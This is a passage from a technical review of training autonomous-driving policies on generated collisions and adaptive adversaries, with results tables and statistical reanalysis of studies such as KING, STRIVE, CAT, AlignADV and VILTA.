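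Hanselmann and colleagues don't give the size of the held-out test set. Twenty per cent of 300 would be 60 cases, but the reported crash rates are four sevenths and two sevenths, which 60 cases cannot produce. A set of 56 or 63 would fit. With 56 cases, the regular-only policy would have crashed in 32 and the policy trained on both datasets in 16. The 95 per cent confidence intervals would then be about 44 to 69 per cent and 18 to 42 per cent, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The paper reports standard deviations of zero for these rates because repeated evaluations of the same trained policy gave the same result. These don't show how much the rates would vary if the training were repeated.

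### When tuning on hard cases makes ordinary driving worse

STRIVE's experiment involves no imitation learning, but it shows the downside of tuning on hard cases more clearly than KING's. Rempe and colleagues tested all 432 settings of their rule-based planner and chose the one with the fewest collisions, first on 800 ordinary scenes and then on ordinary scenes combined with generated collisions. They also built a version with a second driving mode. The table compares the three versions on held-out scenes. The hard scenes include only those in which at least one setting could avoid a collision.

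| Planner | Crashed, ordinary scenes | Crashed, hard scenes | Impact speed, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Tuned on both | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Second mode for danger | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |

Whether tuning on both sets makes the planner safer overall depends on how common hard scenes are. Let h be their share of all scenes. The two tuned planners crash equally often when

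4.6(1 − h) + 68.6h = 6.0(1 − h) + 51.4h.

This simplifies to 17.2h = 1.4(1 − h), so h = 1.4/18.6, or about 7.5 per cent. If hard scenes are rarer than that, the planner tuned on both sets crashes more often overall.

Hard scenes are almost certainly much rarer on real roads. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03 per cent of driving time. This is a share of time rather than of scenes, but 0.03 per cent is only 1/250 of the break-even point. If h were 0.03 per cent, the overall crash rate would rise from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent, and the improvement on hard scenes would hardly affect it.

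The break-even point depends on how much of the 1.4-percentage-point increase in ordinary crashes is real. Recorded traffic doesn't react to the ego vehicle, so some crashes in these scenes would not happen on a road. Even with the best setting for each scene, the planner crashed in 3.2 per cent of scenes. If part of the increase is also an artefact, the true break-even point is lower.

The planner tuned on both sets crashed in fewer hard scenes, but at an average of 13.9 metres per second instead of 10.5. The energy of an impact grows with the square of its speed, so a rough measure of danger is the crash rate multiplied by the squared average speed. By this measure, the planner became about 30 per cent more dangerous after tuning, even in the hard scenes. The test may also have been very small, since the three crash rates for hard scenes are consistent with 24, 18 and 19 crashes in a set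 of only 35 scenes.

### A learned second mode

Rempe and colleagues attribute the planner's worse driving in ordinary scenes to its single set of parameters, which has to suit every situation. They added a second set, tuned only on collision scenes, and a neural network that selects which set to use based on the last two seconds of traffic. They trained the network on ordinary scenes and more than 1,000 generated collisions.

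The two-mode planner crashed no more often than the original in ordinary scenes, and it crashed in 54.3 per cent of hard scenes, compared with 68.6 per cent for the original. It is therefore safer than the original however rare hard scenes are. The planner tuned on both sets would be safer than the two-mode planner only if about a third of all scenes were hard.

An idealized version, which switched modes two seconds before each expected crash, did no better than the learned one, so recognizing danger better would have helped little with these parameters. However, the network was trained and tested on collisions from the same generator. It may have learned to recognize how STRIVE's adversaries drive, in which case it would be less useful against other kinds of dangerous driving.

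A neural driving policy can learn a similar distinction without a separate switch if its input shows when a situation is dangerous. If it does, training on hard cases need not change its ordinary driving. AIM-BEV seems to have managed this to some extent. The version trained on both datasets did as well on the held-out collisions as the one trained only on collisions, and completed more of its Town10 routes.

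### Giving more weight to recorded scenes

A developer can also train on a policy's failures without generating any collisions. In *CW-ERM*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first trained a policy by behaviour cloning and let it drive through its own training scenes in a closed-loop simulator. They marked the scenes where it crashed or strayed more than four metres from the recorded path. They then trained a new policy on the same recordings, with the marked scenes repeated up to 50 times.

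Repeating a scene w times has the same effect on the average loss as multiplying its loss by w. Reweighting scenes this way keeps the human driver's actions as labels, so it needs no substitute expert. It also needs no check that a collision can be avoided, because a human has already driven safely through every scene, but it can't add dangerous situations that aren't in the recordings.

Kumar and colleagues used 180 hours of driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto for training and 60 hours for testing. The table gives the number of test scenes with each kind of failure. The last three policies also trained with perturbations.

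| Training | Front collisions | Side collisions | Rear collisions | Far from recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 67 | 97 | 114 | 75 |
| With perturbations | 14 | 55 | 34 | 35 |
| Front-collision scenes repeated | 9 | 52 | 38 | 39 |
| Side-collision scenes repeated | 11 | 47 | 31 | 35 |
| Far-from-path scenes repeated | 10 | 50 | 40 | 28 |

Each version reduced the failure it targeted by 15 to 36 per cent compared with training with perturbations alone. However, the counts are small, and the 95 per cent intervals for front collisions overlap, at 8 to 24 without repeating failed scenes and 5 to 17 with repetition. Perturbations reduced front collisions much more, from 67 to 14. They are therefore the better place to start, and repeating failed scenes may bring a modest further gain.

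Rear collisions are a poor guide for choosing which scenes to repeat, because many occur only because replayed cars don't brake for the ego vehicle. A policy can avoid these crashes by driving faster, which may be the wrong behavior to learn. *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field* (Du, 2022) trained a planner to speed up when another car approached from behind. In 1,250 generated critical scenarios, rear collisions fell from seven to five, but moments of aggressive driving, in which a model of perceived risk exceeded a set limit, rose from 60 to 111. The increase in aggressive driving is hard to dismiss, while a reduction of two crashes could easily be chance.

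### Attacking a copy of the planner

KING's fine-tuning experiment used a policy that is given the exact positions of other vehicles. Planners that drive from camera images are harder to fine-tune this way because every generated case needs realistic video. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* reports fine-tuning camera-based planners with only 50 scenes each.

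The team tested two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded streets and puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the ego vehicle's way. In 96 per cent of crashes, the planner had detected the other vehicle for at least half of the time that it was 5 to 35 metres away. The team concluded that planning was at fault, so they fine-tuned only the planning head, the part of each network that produces the path. However, a planner can detect a vehicle and still misjudge its speed or direction, so poor prediction may have caused some of these crashes.

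To search for collisions cheaply, the team built a copy, or surrogate, of each planner that needs no images:

π̂(b) = H(A(b)).

Here b contains the true positions of vehicles and lanes, and H is the planner's own planning head with its weights frozen. The adapter A is a small network that converts b into the internal features that H normally receives from the cameras. Training adjusts only A, to minimize

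‖A(b) − c‖² + 0.1 ‖π̂(b) − τ‖²,

where c is the features and τ the path that the real planner produced in the same scene. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The adapter has 0.83 million weights, compared with about 90 million in each planner.

An optimizer then adjusts an adversary's steering and acceleration so that it and the ego vehicle reach the same place at the same time. The optimizer's gradients pass through the surrogate, so unlike KING's, they include the policy's response to the adversary. For each scene, the search keeps the closest attack for each of 25 combinations of approach angle and timing, then uses the closest of these as the training case.

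The surrogate's main weakness is its recall, the share of the real planner's collisions that it predicts. The team measured this on 5,119 recorded scenes. For DiffusionDrive, the published rates correspond to 68 scenes where the real planner's path led to a collision, 55 where the surrogate's did, and 37 where both did. Recall is 37/68 = 0.544, and precision, the share of predicted collisions that are real, is 37/55 = 0.673. For SparseDrive, recall is 0.573 and precision is 0.603.

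Low recall means the search can miss entire weaknesses of the real planner. Some attacks also fail because of low precision. In the final scenes, SparseDrive crashed in 32 of 50 and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. The remaining scenes still provide a safe response to a threatening car, but the planner being tested doesn't crash in them.

### Choosing the escape label

The training label for each scene is an escape path that avoids the attacker. A solver holds the attacker's path fixed and searches for the ego path that stays furthest from it. The escape path must also stay on the road, miss all other vehicles and keep to the route. The solver allows one second for a reaction and rejects the scene if no path then clears the attacker by 4 metres, which removed 15 per cent of the attacks. The delay makes the label more realistic than an instant response, but the solver still uses the attacker's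 future path.

To test how much the label matters, the team fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes three times, using a different type of label each time. Before fine-tuning, the planner crashed in 37.5 per cent of NeuroNCAP tests. The rate fell to 34.3 per cent with paths from a learned path generator, 33.1 per cent with maximum braking and 30.8 per cent with escape paths from the solver. Braking did almost as well as the solver because NeuroNCAP's scenarios have one adversary and no cross traffic, so stopping usually prevents a collision. In busier traffic, a planner that always stopped might cause a different crash.

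### Scenes aimed at one planner

The team compared its scenes with several alternatives, using 50 scenes each time. The table gives NeuroNCAP collision rates, averaged over three training runs for each fine-tuned planner.

| Fine-tuning scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Displaced ego vehicle, human recovery paths | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
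| Near misses, recorded path as label | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Both planners did best when trained on attacks aimed at them. When each was trained on the other's scenes instead, SparseDrive kept most of the benefit (a reduction of 12.3 percentage points, compared with 15.8), but DiffusionDrive kept much less (6.7 points, compared with 18.3).

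The scripted scenes in the table used the weaker labels from the learned path generator. When labelled with the solver's escapes instead, they brought DiffusionDrive's rate down to 30.8 per cent, the same as attacks optimized against SparseDrive. Attacks optimized against DiffusionDrive itself lowered the rate by a further 11.6 points. This is the study's best evidence for targeting a specific planner, though it comes from one simulator, and DiffusionDrive's final rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

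Ordinary driving changed little on recorded nuScenes scenes. The average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres for SparseDrive and barely rose for DiffusionDrive, while collision rates fell slightly. But this is an open-loop test, so it can't show whether the planners now stop unnecessarily. In KING's experiment, training only on collisions led to unfinished routes in closed-loop driving, and this study did not run closed-loop tests in ordinary traffic.

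### How much of the mixture should be collisions

The studies used different values of q. KING used 40 per cent, while the surrogate study repeated each scene eight times to reach 13.6 per cent. SafeFusion, the path-scoring method, used one batch of collision data for every ten of regular data, and doubling that share made its ordinary driving worse.

All of these shares are far above the frequency of danger on real roads. A high share can be reasonable, because at a realistic one the network would almost never train on a collision case. It becomes harmful when the policy can't distinguish dangerous scenes from ordinary ones and has to compromise between them, as STRIVE's planner did. The right share depends on what the policy can observe and learn, so a value that worked for one policy may not suit another.

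Repetition also has limits. With eight copies of each scene and 30 passes through the data, the surrogate team's planners trained on every generated scene 240 times. A network could start to memorize 50 scenes at that rate, but the planners also improved in NeuroNCAP, which uses different scenes and a different rendering method, so they learned something more general. In Kumar and colleagues' validation tests, side collisions fell as the marked scenes were repeated up to 50 times, then began to rise with more repetition.

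### Head-on threats remain the hardest

Fine-tuning helped most against vehicles coming from the side. On NeuroNCAP's five-point scale, SparseDrive's score for side threats rose from 3.40 to 4.91, and DiffusionDrive's rose from 2.85 to 4.35. For frontal threats, SparseDrive's score rose only from 3.69 to 4.01, and DiffusionDrive's from 3.22 to 3.86.

An oncoming car is harder to avoid by braking alone. If two cars approach each other, each at 10 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres closes in two seconds. Stopping gives the ego vehicle more time but leaves it in the other car's path, so it may also have to steer left or right out of its lane.

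On frontal threats, SparseDrive scored higher after training on the scripted scenes (4.13) or the near misses (4.28) than after training on attacks aimed at itself. A mixture of targeted attacks and scripted frontal cases might therefore do better than either alone, but the team did not test one.

The search also found almost no head-on attacks against DiffusionDrive, and most of its scenes were cut-ins. The surrogate's low recall is a more likely reason for this than the team's interpretation, which is that DiffusionDrive is particularly weak against cut-ins. Before fine-tuning, the planner crashed in 57 per cent of NeuroNCAP's frontal tests and 50 per cent of its side tests, so it also struggled with oncoming vehicles. The team reports no second search against the fine-tuned planners, so it is unknown which attacks would still make them crash.

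## Training against an adversary that adapts to the policy

A policy learns less and less from a fixed set of collisions as training goes on. Once it avoids them all, its loss on them is small, even though other traffic could still make it crash. The policy can also avoid them just by driving a little slower, as in KING's fine-tuning experiment. A new search would adjust the adversary's timing to the slower speed.

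Adversarial training therefore repeats the search while the policy learns, so that each version of the policy meets traffic aimed at its current weaknesses.

### The min-max objective

The goal is to find the policy whose worst case is least bad:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ(s) of L(π_θ, δ, s) ].

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, s for a recorded traffic scene, Δ(s) for the allowed changes to the other vehicles' behaviour in that scene, and L for the loss. E averages over scenes. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead maximizes its total reward and the adversary minimizes it.

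Training alternates between two steps. The inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for the change δ* that most increases the loss. The outer update then holds δ* fixed and adjusts the weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(π_θ, δ*, s),

where η is a small step size and the gradient is with respect to θ. The updated policy may have a different worst case, so the search starts again.

If the search finds the exact maximum, and there is only one, the outer update uses the correct gradient. A small change in the weights also moves the maximum, but this movement hardly affects the loss because the loss is flat there. Real searches find a bad case but not necessarily the worst one, and training protects the policy only against the kinds of cases the search can find.

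The inner search also has to be fast. In one comparison, STRIVE took about 153 seconds per scene, so 10,000 searches would take almost 18 days.

### One round of CAT

*CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cut this time to 3.3 seconds per scene, or about nine hours for 10,000 searches. It picks an adversary's path from a short list instead of optimizing one. RCG and SAGE later tried to make CAT's generator more realistic.

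The experiments use 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, replayed in MetaDrive. The first second of each scene stays as recorded. The adversary is a vehicle that the dataset marks as relevant to the ego vehicle.

A round begins with a randomly chosen training scene. The program retrieves the policy's last five drives through that scene, along with how probable each was under the policy. A motion-prediction model called DenseTNT then proposes 32 paths for the adversary and gives each a probability. The program compares every adversary path with every ego drive, checks whether the two vehicles would overlap, and computes

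score(i) = pᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ · 0.99^k(i, j),

where pᵢ is the probability of adversary path i, qⱼ is the probability of ego drive j, and k(i, j) is the time step at which the vehicles first overlap. Pairs that never overlap add nothing. The factor 0.99 discounts later collisions because predictions become less reliable with time.

Suppose the five ego drives each have a weight of 0.2. One adversary path has a probability of 0.1 and hits four of the drives at step 20, so its score is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.065. Another has a probability of 0.3 but hits only one drive, also at step 20, so its score is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.049. CAT chooses the first path. If the policy learns to avoid that path, its recent drives change, and CAT may choose the second path the next time the scene comes up.

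The simulator then replays the scene with the chosen path while the policy drives. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, rewarding progress and penalizing collisions, and the new drive replaces the oldest of the five stored drives. The search needs no gradients from the policy, but it can only find collisions among the 32 candidate paths, and the stored drives do not react to the new adversary. Even so, a trained driving policy crashed in 69 per cent of 100 test scenes with CAT's adversary and 66 per cent with STRIVE's, compared with 14 per cent when the scenes were unaltered.

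### Adaptive attacks compared with a fixed set

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch in four ways on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100. For the adversarial test, they ran CAT against each finished policy.

| Training traffic | Crashed, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Crashed, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
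| Attacks written as rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed set of generated attacks | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

CAT reduced crashes by about 9 percentage points more than the fixed set did in adversarial traffic, and by about 4 points more in ordinary traffic. This supports adapting the attacks, but the fixed attacks also differed in that they aimed at the path the human had driven, not at any version of the policy. A fixed set aimed at a partly trained policy, like the set in KING's fine-tuning experiment, might have done better. The adversarial test also favours CAT because it uses the same generator as CAT's training.

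Training against rule-based attacks reduced crashes in ordinary traffic but also cut route completion by more than 10 points, so crash rates alone are not enough to judge a policy. Since crashes fell, they can't explain the lost progress, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to over-cautious driving. CAT's policy lost less than half a point of route completion. Zhang and colleagues think this is because CAT draws its attacks from a model of real traffic, so the policy doesn't learn to expect absurd behaviour from every car.

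### Fresh labels for an imitation learner

Most adversarial training in traffic uses reinforcement learning because a reward function can score any outcome. If a van swerves in a way no recording contains, the simulator can still measure whether the policy crashed and how far it got. Behaviour cloning would need a new label for that scene.

An imitation learner would therefore need an extra step between the search and the update. An expert would have to drive through the changed scene to supply new labels, and the program would have to discard the scene if the expert crashed. To correct covariate shift, the expert would also have to label the states that the policy itself reaches, as in DAgger. The whole process would have to be repeated whenever the adversary changed.

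KING's privileged expert or the escape-path solver from the surrogate study could do this without a human. But both use the adversary's future path, and the policy would copy their limitations in every round. Zhang and colleagues describe CAT as compatible with imitation learning but leave testing this to future work.

### From the hardest cases to learnable ones

Unavoidable crashes are a particular problem in reinforcement learning because, if every action ends in the same penalty, the reward does not show which action was better. The policy may instead learn to stay far from other traffic.

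In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) try to select cases that are solvable but still difficult for the current policy. Their method, AlignADV, starts from the same 32 candidate paths as CAT. A privileged rule-based expert drives through the scene once for each candidate. A case counts as solvable if the expert hits nothing and completes at least 85 per cent of the route.

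The path generator then trains on these results, using the same preference loss as SAGE to make the solvable path in each pair of candidates more likely. If the expert fails with every candidate, the generator learns to favour the path that lets the expert get further. After this training, the share of solvable paths rose from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent, while the average shortest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

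So only about 4 per cent of the paths were unsolvable to begin with. But CAT selects for collisions, so it probably picks unsolvable paths more than 4 per cent of the time, and they may matter more as a result. Using the expert to judge solvability has the same weaknesses as KING's test of avoidability. This expert also uses information about the future, and because it stays on its reference lane, it may judge a path unsolvable when a swerve would avoid the collision.

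Solvability doesn't depend on the policy in training, so a second network predicts whether the current policy will succeed. One of its inputs is a "behavioural fingerprint", which consists of the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed situations. It also receives the policy's actions in 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scene, with estimates of how good those actions are. If the predicted chance of success is p̂, the scene's sampling weight is

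w = 1 − p̂.

A scene with p̂ = 0.4 therefore comes up six times as often as one with p̂ = 0.9. The program updates the predictions every 25,000 steps over a million steps of training. The predictions are correct 73 per cent of the time, and 88.5 per cent of cases end in failure among the tenth where the network is most confident of failure.

This rule still gives the most weight to the cases the policy is least likely to pass. A weight such as p̂(1 − p̂) would instead favour cases the policy passes about half the time. Only the solvability test distinguishes AlignADV's "learnable" cases from the hardest ones.

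Mei and colleagues tested the policies in 98 scenes. The first three rows of the table show the results of changing the generator, and the last three show the results of changing how training picks scenes.

| Training traffic | Choice of scenes | Crashed, normal | Route completed, normal | Crashed, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | Random | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
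| CAT | Random | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable attacks | Random | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable attacks | Fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% |
| Solvable attacks | Policy's past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% |
| Solvable attacks | Predicted success | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

The full method did better than CAT on all four measures, in both normal and adversarial traffic. Using solvable attacks alone lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. Adding success prediction lowered it by another 3 points, equivalent to three scenes. The other two ways of choosing scenes did no better than random choice in adversarial traffic, so the benefit seems to depend on judging the current policy.

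AlignADV reached a crash rate below 16 per cent in 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than CAT, but that figure excludes preparation. The team first had to train and test other policies to provide examples for the success predictor, which also relies on two expert networks.

AlignADV could be adapted to imitation learning more easily than CAT because its expert already drives through the candidate scenes. Mei and colleagues use only the expert's success or failure, but its actions could also serve as training labels.

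### A vision-language model as the adversary

CAT and AlignADV choose from paths that a model trained on ordinary traffic predicts as possible. To go beyond that range, *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

VILTA trains policies by reinforcement learning in CARLA. During a drive, it selects the nearest vehicle within a danger zone around the ego vehicle and uses a fixed rule to assign it a manoeuvre based on its position. For example, a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and one in the lane to the right cuts in. The general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash then receives a top-down picture and the recent motion of both vehicles, assesses the danger and returns an edited path.

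The model edits a simple predicted path. When it generated paths from scratch instead, they were varied but came no closer to the ego vehicle than ordinary traffic did. Another program smooths the edited path, blends its beginning with the original and uses a controller to make the vehicle follow it.

The policies trained in one town and drove in three, and the table averages the results over those three towns. VLM-RL uses a vision-language model to compute rewards and has no adversary.

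| Policy | Crashed, VILTA's adversary | Route completed, VILTA's adversary | Crashed, normal | Route completed, normal | Collisions per km, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 70% | 25% | 85% | 6.0 |
| CAT | 57% | 63% | 29% | 88% | 1.6 |
| VILTA | 34% | 79% | 21% | 90% | 4.8 |

VILTA did best against its own adversary, as expected. In normal traffic it also crashed in the fewest runs, but the published rates appear to come from only 90 runs per policy, with 19 crashes for VILTA, 23 for VLM-RL and 26 for CAT, so the difference could be chance. VILTA also had three times as many collisions per kilometre as CAT, mostly because of one town, and its average speed was 5 per cent lower than VLM-RL's. The results suggest that training against the adversary did not ruin driving in normal traffic, but they do not show that the training made it safer.

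It is also unclear how much the adversary contributed. VILTA's reward includes a term for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. In adversarial runs in the training town, the policy crashed 50 per cent of the time with that term and 60 per cent without it, compared with 57 per cent for VLM-RL.

Training with a smaller share of adversarial scenes gave better results. The main experiments used one adversarial scene for every two normal ones, and the adversarial crash rate in the training town was 50 per cent. With one in every four, eight or sixteen, the rate fell to between 27 and 30 per cent. Chen and colleagues recommend one in eight.

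### Adversaries that corrupt observations

An adversary can also leave the traffic alone and change what the policy observes. Let o be the true observation and o′ the corrupted one. The bounded-error formulation is

o′ = o + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the observation.

If ε is 0.05, the adversary can change each input by at most 0.05 on the policy's input scale. It cannot delete a lorry within that limit, but it can shift every reading slightly in the most harmful direction. Sensor faults are rarely so well coordinated, so these errors are a demanding test of the policy.

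*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this formulation in a method called IGCARL. The driving policy controls only acceleration. It observes the car's own speed and heading, along with the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, so it can plan a series of small errors that leads to a crash several steps later, whereas many earlier adversaries chose each error for its immediate effect.

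The adversary receives a reward only for collisions. In a zero-sum game, its reward would be the negative of the policy's reward, which also depends on speed, so it might learn just to slow the car down. Fan and colleagues call their version general-sum because the two rewards don't add up to zero.

The driving policy maximizes its own reward under two constraints. With correct observations, its actions must carry a low estimated risk of collision. Its actions must also change little when the observations contain errors:

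E[ ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖² ] ≤ 0.01.

Each constraint has a penalty weight λ, which changes after every update:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − limit)),

where C is the constraint's current value and α a step size. The penalty grows while the policy breaks the constraint and shrinks once it complies. The second constraint would be useless alone, because a policy that always accelerates satisfies it perfectly.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on one manoeuvre, a left turn across oncoming traffic, in the SUMO simulator. The table shows the share of turns completed without a collision. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning method, and DARRL is an earlier method that also trains against observation errors.

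| Largest error, ε | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The paper's abstract claims that IGCARL raises the success rate by at least 27.9 per cent over earlier methods. This is a relative increase, from 68.2 to 87.2 per cent, or 19 percentage points. The claim holds only for the two larger error sizes. At an error size of 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than both other methods. Without errors, it drove about 4 per cent slower than the fastest method.

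IGCARL also succeeded more often at an error size of 0.05 than at 0.03. An adversary allowed errors of up to 0.05 can also use any smaller error, so a given policy's worst-case success rate cannot be higher at 0.05. If Fan and colleagues tested the same policy at both sizes, the adversary missed attacks at 0.05, and 87 per cent overstates the policy's robustness. If they trained a separate policy for each size, the one trained against larger errors may be more robust.

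### Adversarial training of end-to-end imitation models

Observation errors avoid the labelling problem, because the recorded human path can remain the label however often the adversary changes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, use adversarial training to fine-tune UniAD and VAD, which learn to plan from camera images and recorded driving. Such networks consist of connected modules that track vehicles, map the road, predict motion and plan a path. Their method, MA²T, adds errors to the images and to each module's input. The inner search chooses all the errors together to maximize the sum of the modules' losses, and the outer update adjusts the network to minimize a weighted version of that sum. MA²T increases the weight of modules whose losses are falling slowly.

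The main tests measure the average distance between the planned path and the human's over three seconds. For UniAD, MA²T reduced this distance from 2.14 to 1.65 metres, averaged over six kinds of attack, but increased it from 1.08 to 1.28 metres on uncorrupted images. MA²T would therefore bring UniAD's plans closer to the human's overall only if attacks affected more than about 29 per cent of its driving. Other forms of adversarial training increased the distance on uncorrupted images even more, to between 1.38 and 1.46 metres.

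For VAD, training reduced the average distance between its plans and the human's under attack by only 0.05 metres, and increased that distance on clean images by 0.35 metres. The paper's text reports a reduction of 0.58 metres for VAD, but its table shows none larger than 0.11. After training, VAD's plans were also closer to the human's under some attacks than on clean images, which makes the VAD results hard to interpret.

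These measurements are open-loop, but Zhang and colleagues also report that MA²T made driving more robust in closed-loop CARLA tests, even against natural image corruption.

### Cycling between weaknesses

An adaptive adversary can send a policy round in circles. Here is an invented example with two threats and two habits that a policy might learn:

| Policy's habit | Crashes when a car cuts in | Crashes when a car follows too closely |
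|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard | 10% | 50% |
| Keeps its speed | 60% | 10% |

If the policy brakes hard, the adversary does best by following closely. The policy then learns to keep its speed, the adversary switches to cutting in, and the policy goes back to braking hard. Each round fixes the latest failure but brings back an earlier one, so the policy never gets safer.

Training on both threats stops the cycle. If 44 per cent of the cases are cut-ins, either habit leads to a crash about 32 per cent of the time, so switching between them doesn't help. The policy can improve only by learning to tell the threats apart, which would lower its crash rate to 10 per cent.

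AlignADV is partly protected against cycling because it keeps up to five adversarial versions of each scene, but it deletes the oldest to make room. CAT generates a new attack each time but spreads its training over 400 scenes. *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds, and reports continued improvement as the scenarios become harder. To detect cycling directly, a developer could save adversaries throughout training and test the final policy against all of them. The main results for CAT, AlignADV and VILTA include no such test.

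### Robustness to unfamiliar adversaries

A policy that withstands the adversary it trained against can still fail against another. In the VILTA tests, the policy trained with CAT crashed in 57 per cent of adversarial runs, compared with 48 per cent for VLM-RL, which trained without an adversary. The CAT policy did worse in two of the three towns. Chen and colleagues had moved CAT from MetaDrive to CARLA for this comparison, which may account for some of the failures. But the result also fits CAT's training method, because its adversaries follow paths predicted from recorded traffic, while VILTA's model can propose others. VILTA's policy may likewise be robust only to its own adversary, since the study did not test it against CAT's.

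## Whether the gains carry over to real roads

A policy that crashes less in a simulator may not crash less on the road. The table lists several ways developers can test whether it does, from the furthest from deployment to the closest.

| Test | What the policy observes | Other traffic | Do the policy's actions change what happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out generated cases | Simulated | From the generator used in training | Yes |
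| Independent simulated tests | Simulated | From another source | Yes |
| Recorded real driving | Real | Real | No |
| Closed test track | Real, sometimes with virtual cars added | Staged or virtual | Yes |
| Public road | Real | Real | Yes |

To show that training on generated cases helped, a study has to compare policies that differ only in that training. Most such comparisons took place in simulators, so a test closer to deployment does not always give stronger evidence about training. The fairest comparisons, such as KING's Town10 tests, use traffic from an independent source.

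In one outdoor comparison, Codevilla and colleagues' one-fifth-scale truck needed far fewer interventions when its training data included injected steering noise. This is good evidence that recovery training works on a physical vehicle, but little evidence about whether it helps the vehicle avoid other cars.

### ChauffeurNet on a real car

Bansal and colleagues replaced the planner in a Waymo self-driving car with M4, their model trained with perturbed paths, environment losses and imitation dropout. *ChauffeurNet* reports that the car behaved as it had in simulation. It stopped at stop signs, made turns and drove for long periods without leaving its path.

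ChauffeurNet's input probably made the transfer to real roads easier. The policy plans from a drawn picture of lanes and boxes, which looks much the same whether the boxes come from a simulator or a real perception system. A policy that drives from camera images would also have to handle the difference between rendered and real streets.

The paper presents these runs as videos. It gives no distance driven, number of interventions or crash rate, and it reports no road runs with M0, the model trained without perturbations. M0 also stopped at stop signs and followed lanes in simulation, so M4 doing the same on a road does not show that the perturbations helped. A more useful road test would have used the harder situations in which the models performed differently in simulation, such as a parked car blocking part of a narrow street.

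Bansal and colleagues did not consider their model fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Its input covered only 64 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side, which limited its ability to merge at T-junctions or turn off fast roads. It also sometimes planned turns that the car could not make.

### What recorded street scenes can show

In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on real recordings. Their generator, SCENGE, gives a language model a description of an ordinary scene and prompts it to add a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. An optimizer then moves four background vehicles to crowd the ego vehicle and block its view.

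The team used these scenarios to train a policy by reinforcement learning in CARLA. On routes held out from training, the policy crashed in 3.1 per cent of tests, compared with 4.3 per cent after training on scenarios from the next best generator and 21.6 per cent after training on AdvSim's. In the paper's text the 3.1 per cent is a reduction, but in its table it is the collision rate itself. The table has no entry for the policy before adversarial training.

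For the real data, the team hand-picked 140 segments from nuScenes, totalling 2,700 images. Each segment contained a latent risk, such as a pedestrian standing at the roadside. On average, the adversarially trained policy's path was 21.7 per cent closer to the human driver's than the original policy's was. Liu and colleagues conclude that its decisions were safer.

Adversarial training in CARLA did not make the policy worse at matching human driving in real scenes, and apparently made it better. This matters because a policy could easily learn habits that only suit the simulator. But the test was open-loop, so it cannot show that the policy would have avoided a crash.

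Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb and never steps out, and the human driver passes at 10 metres per second. A policy that does the same has no error, while one that slows at once to 8 metres per second is 4 metres behind the human after two seconds. The cautious policy scores worse on the distance measure, although it would have more time to stop if the pedestrian did step out. A closer match to the recording can therefore mean safer driving, riskier driving or neither. The 21.7 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without the underlying distances, since it could represent a few centimetres or more than a metre.

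### Staging generated scenarios on a closed road

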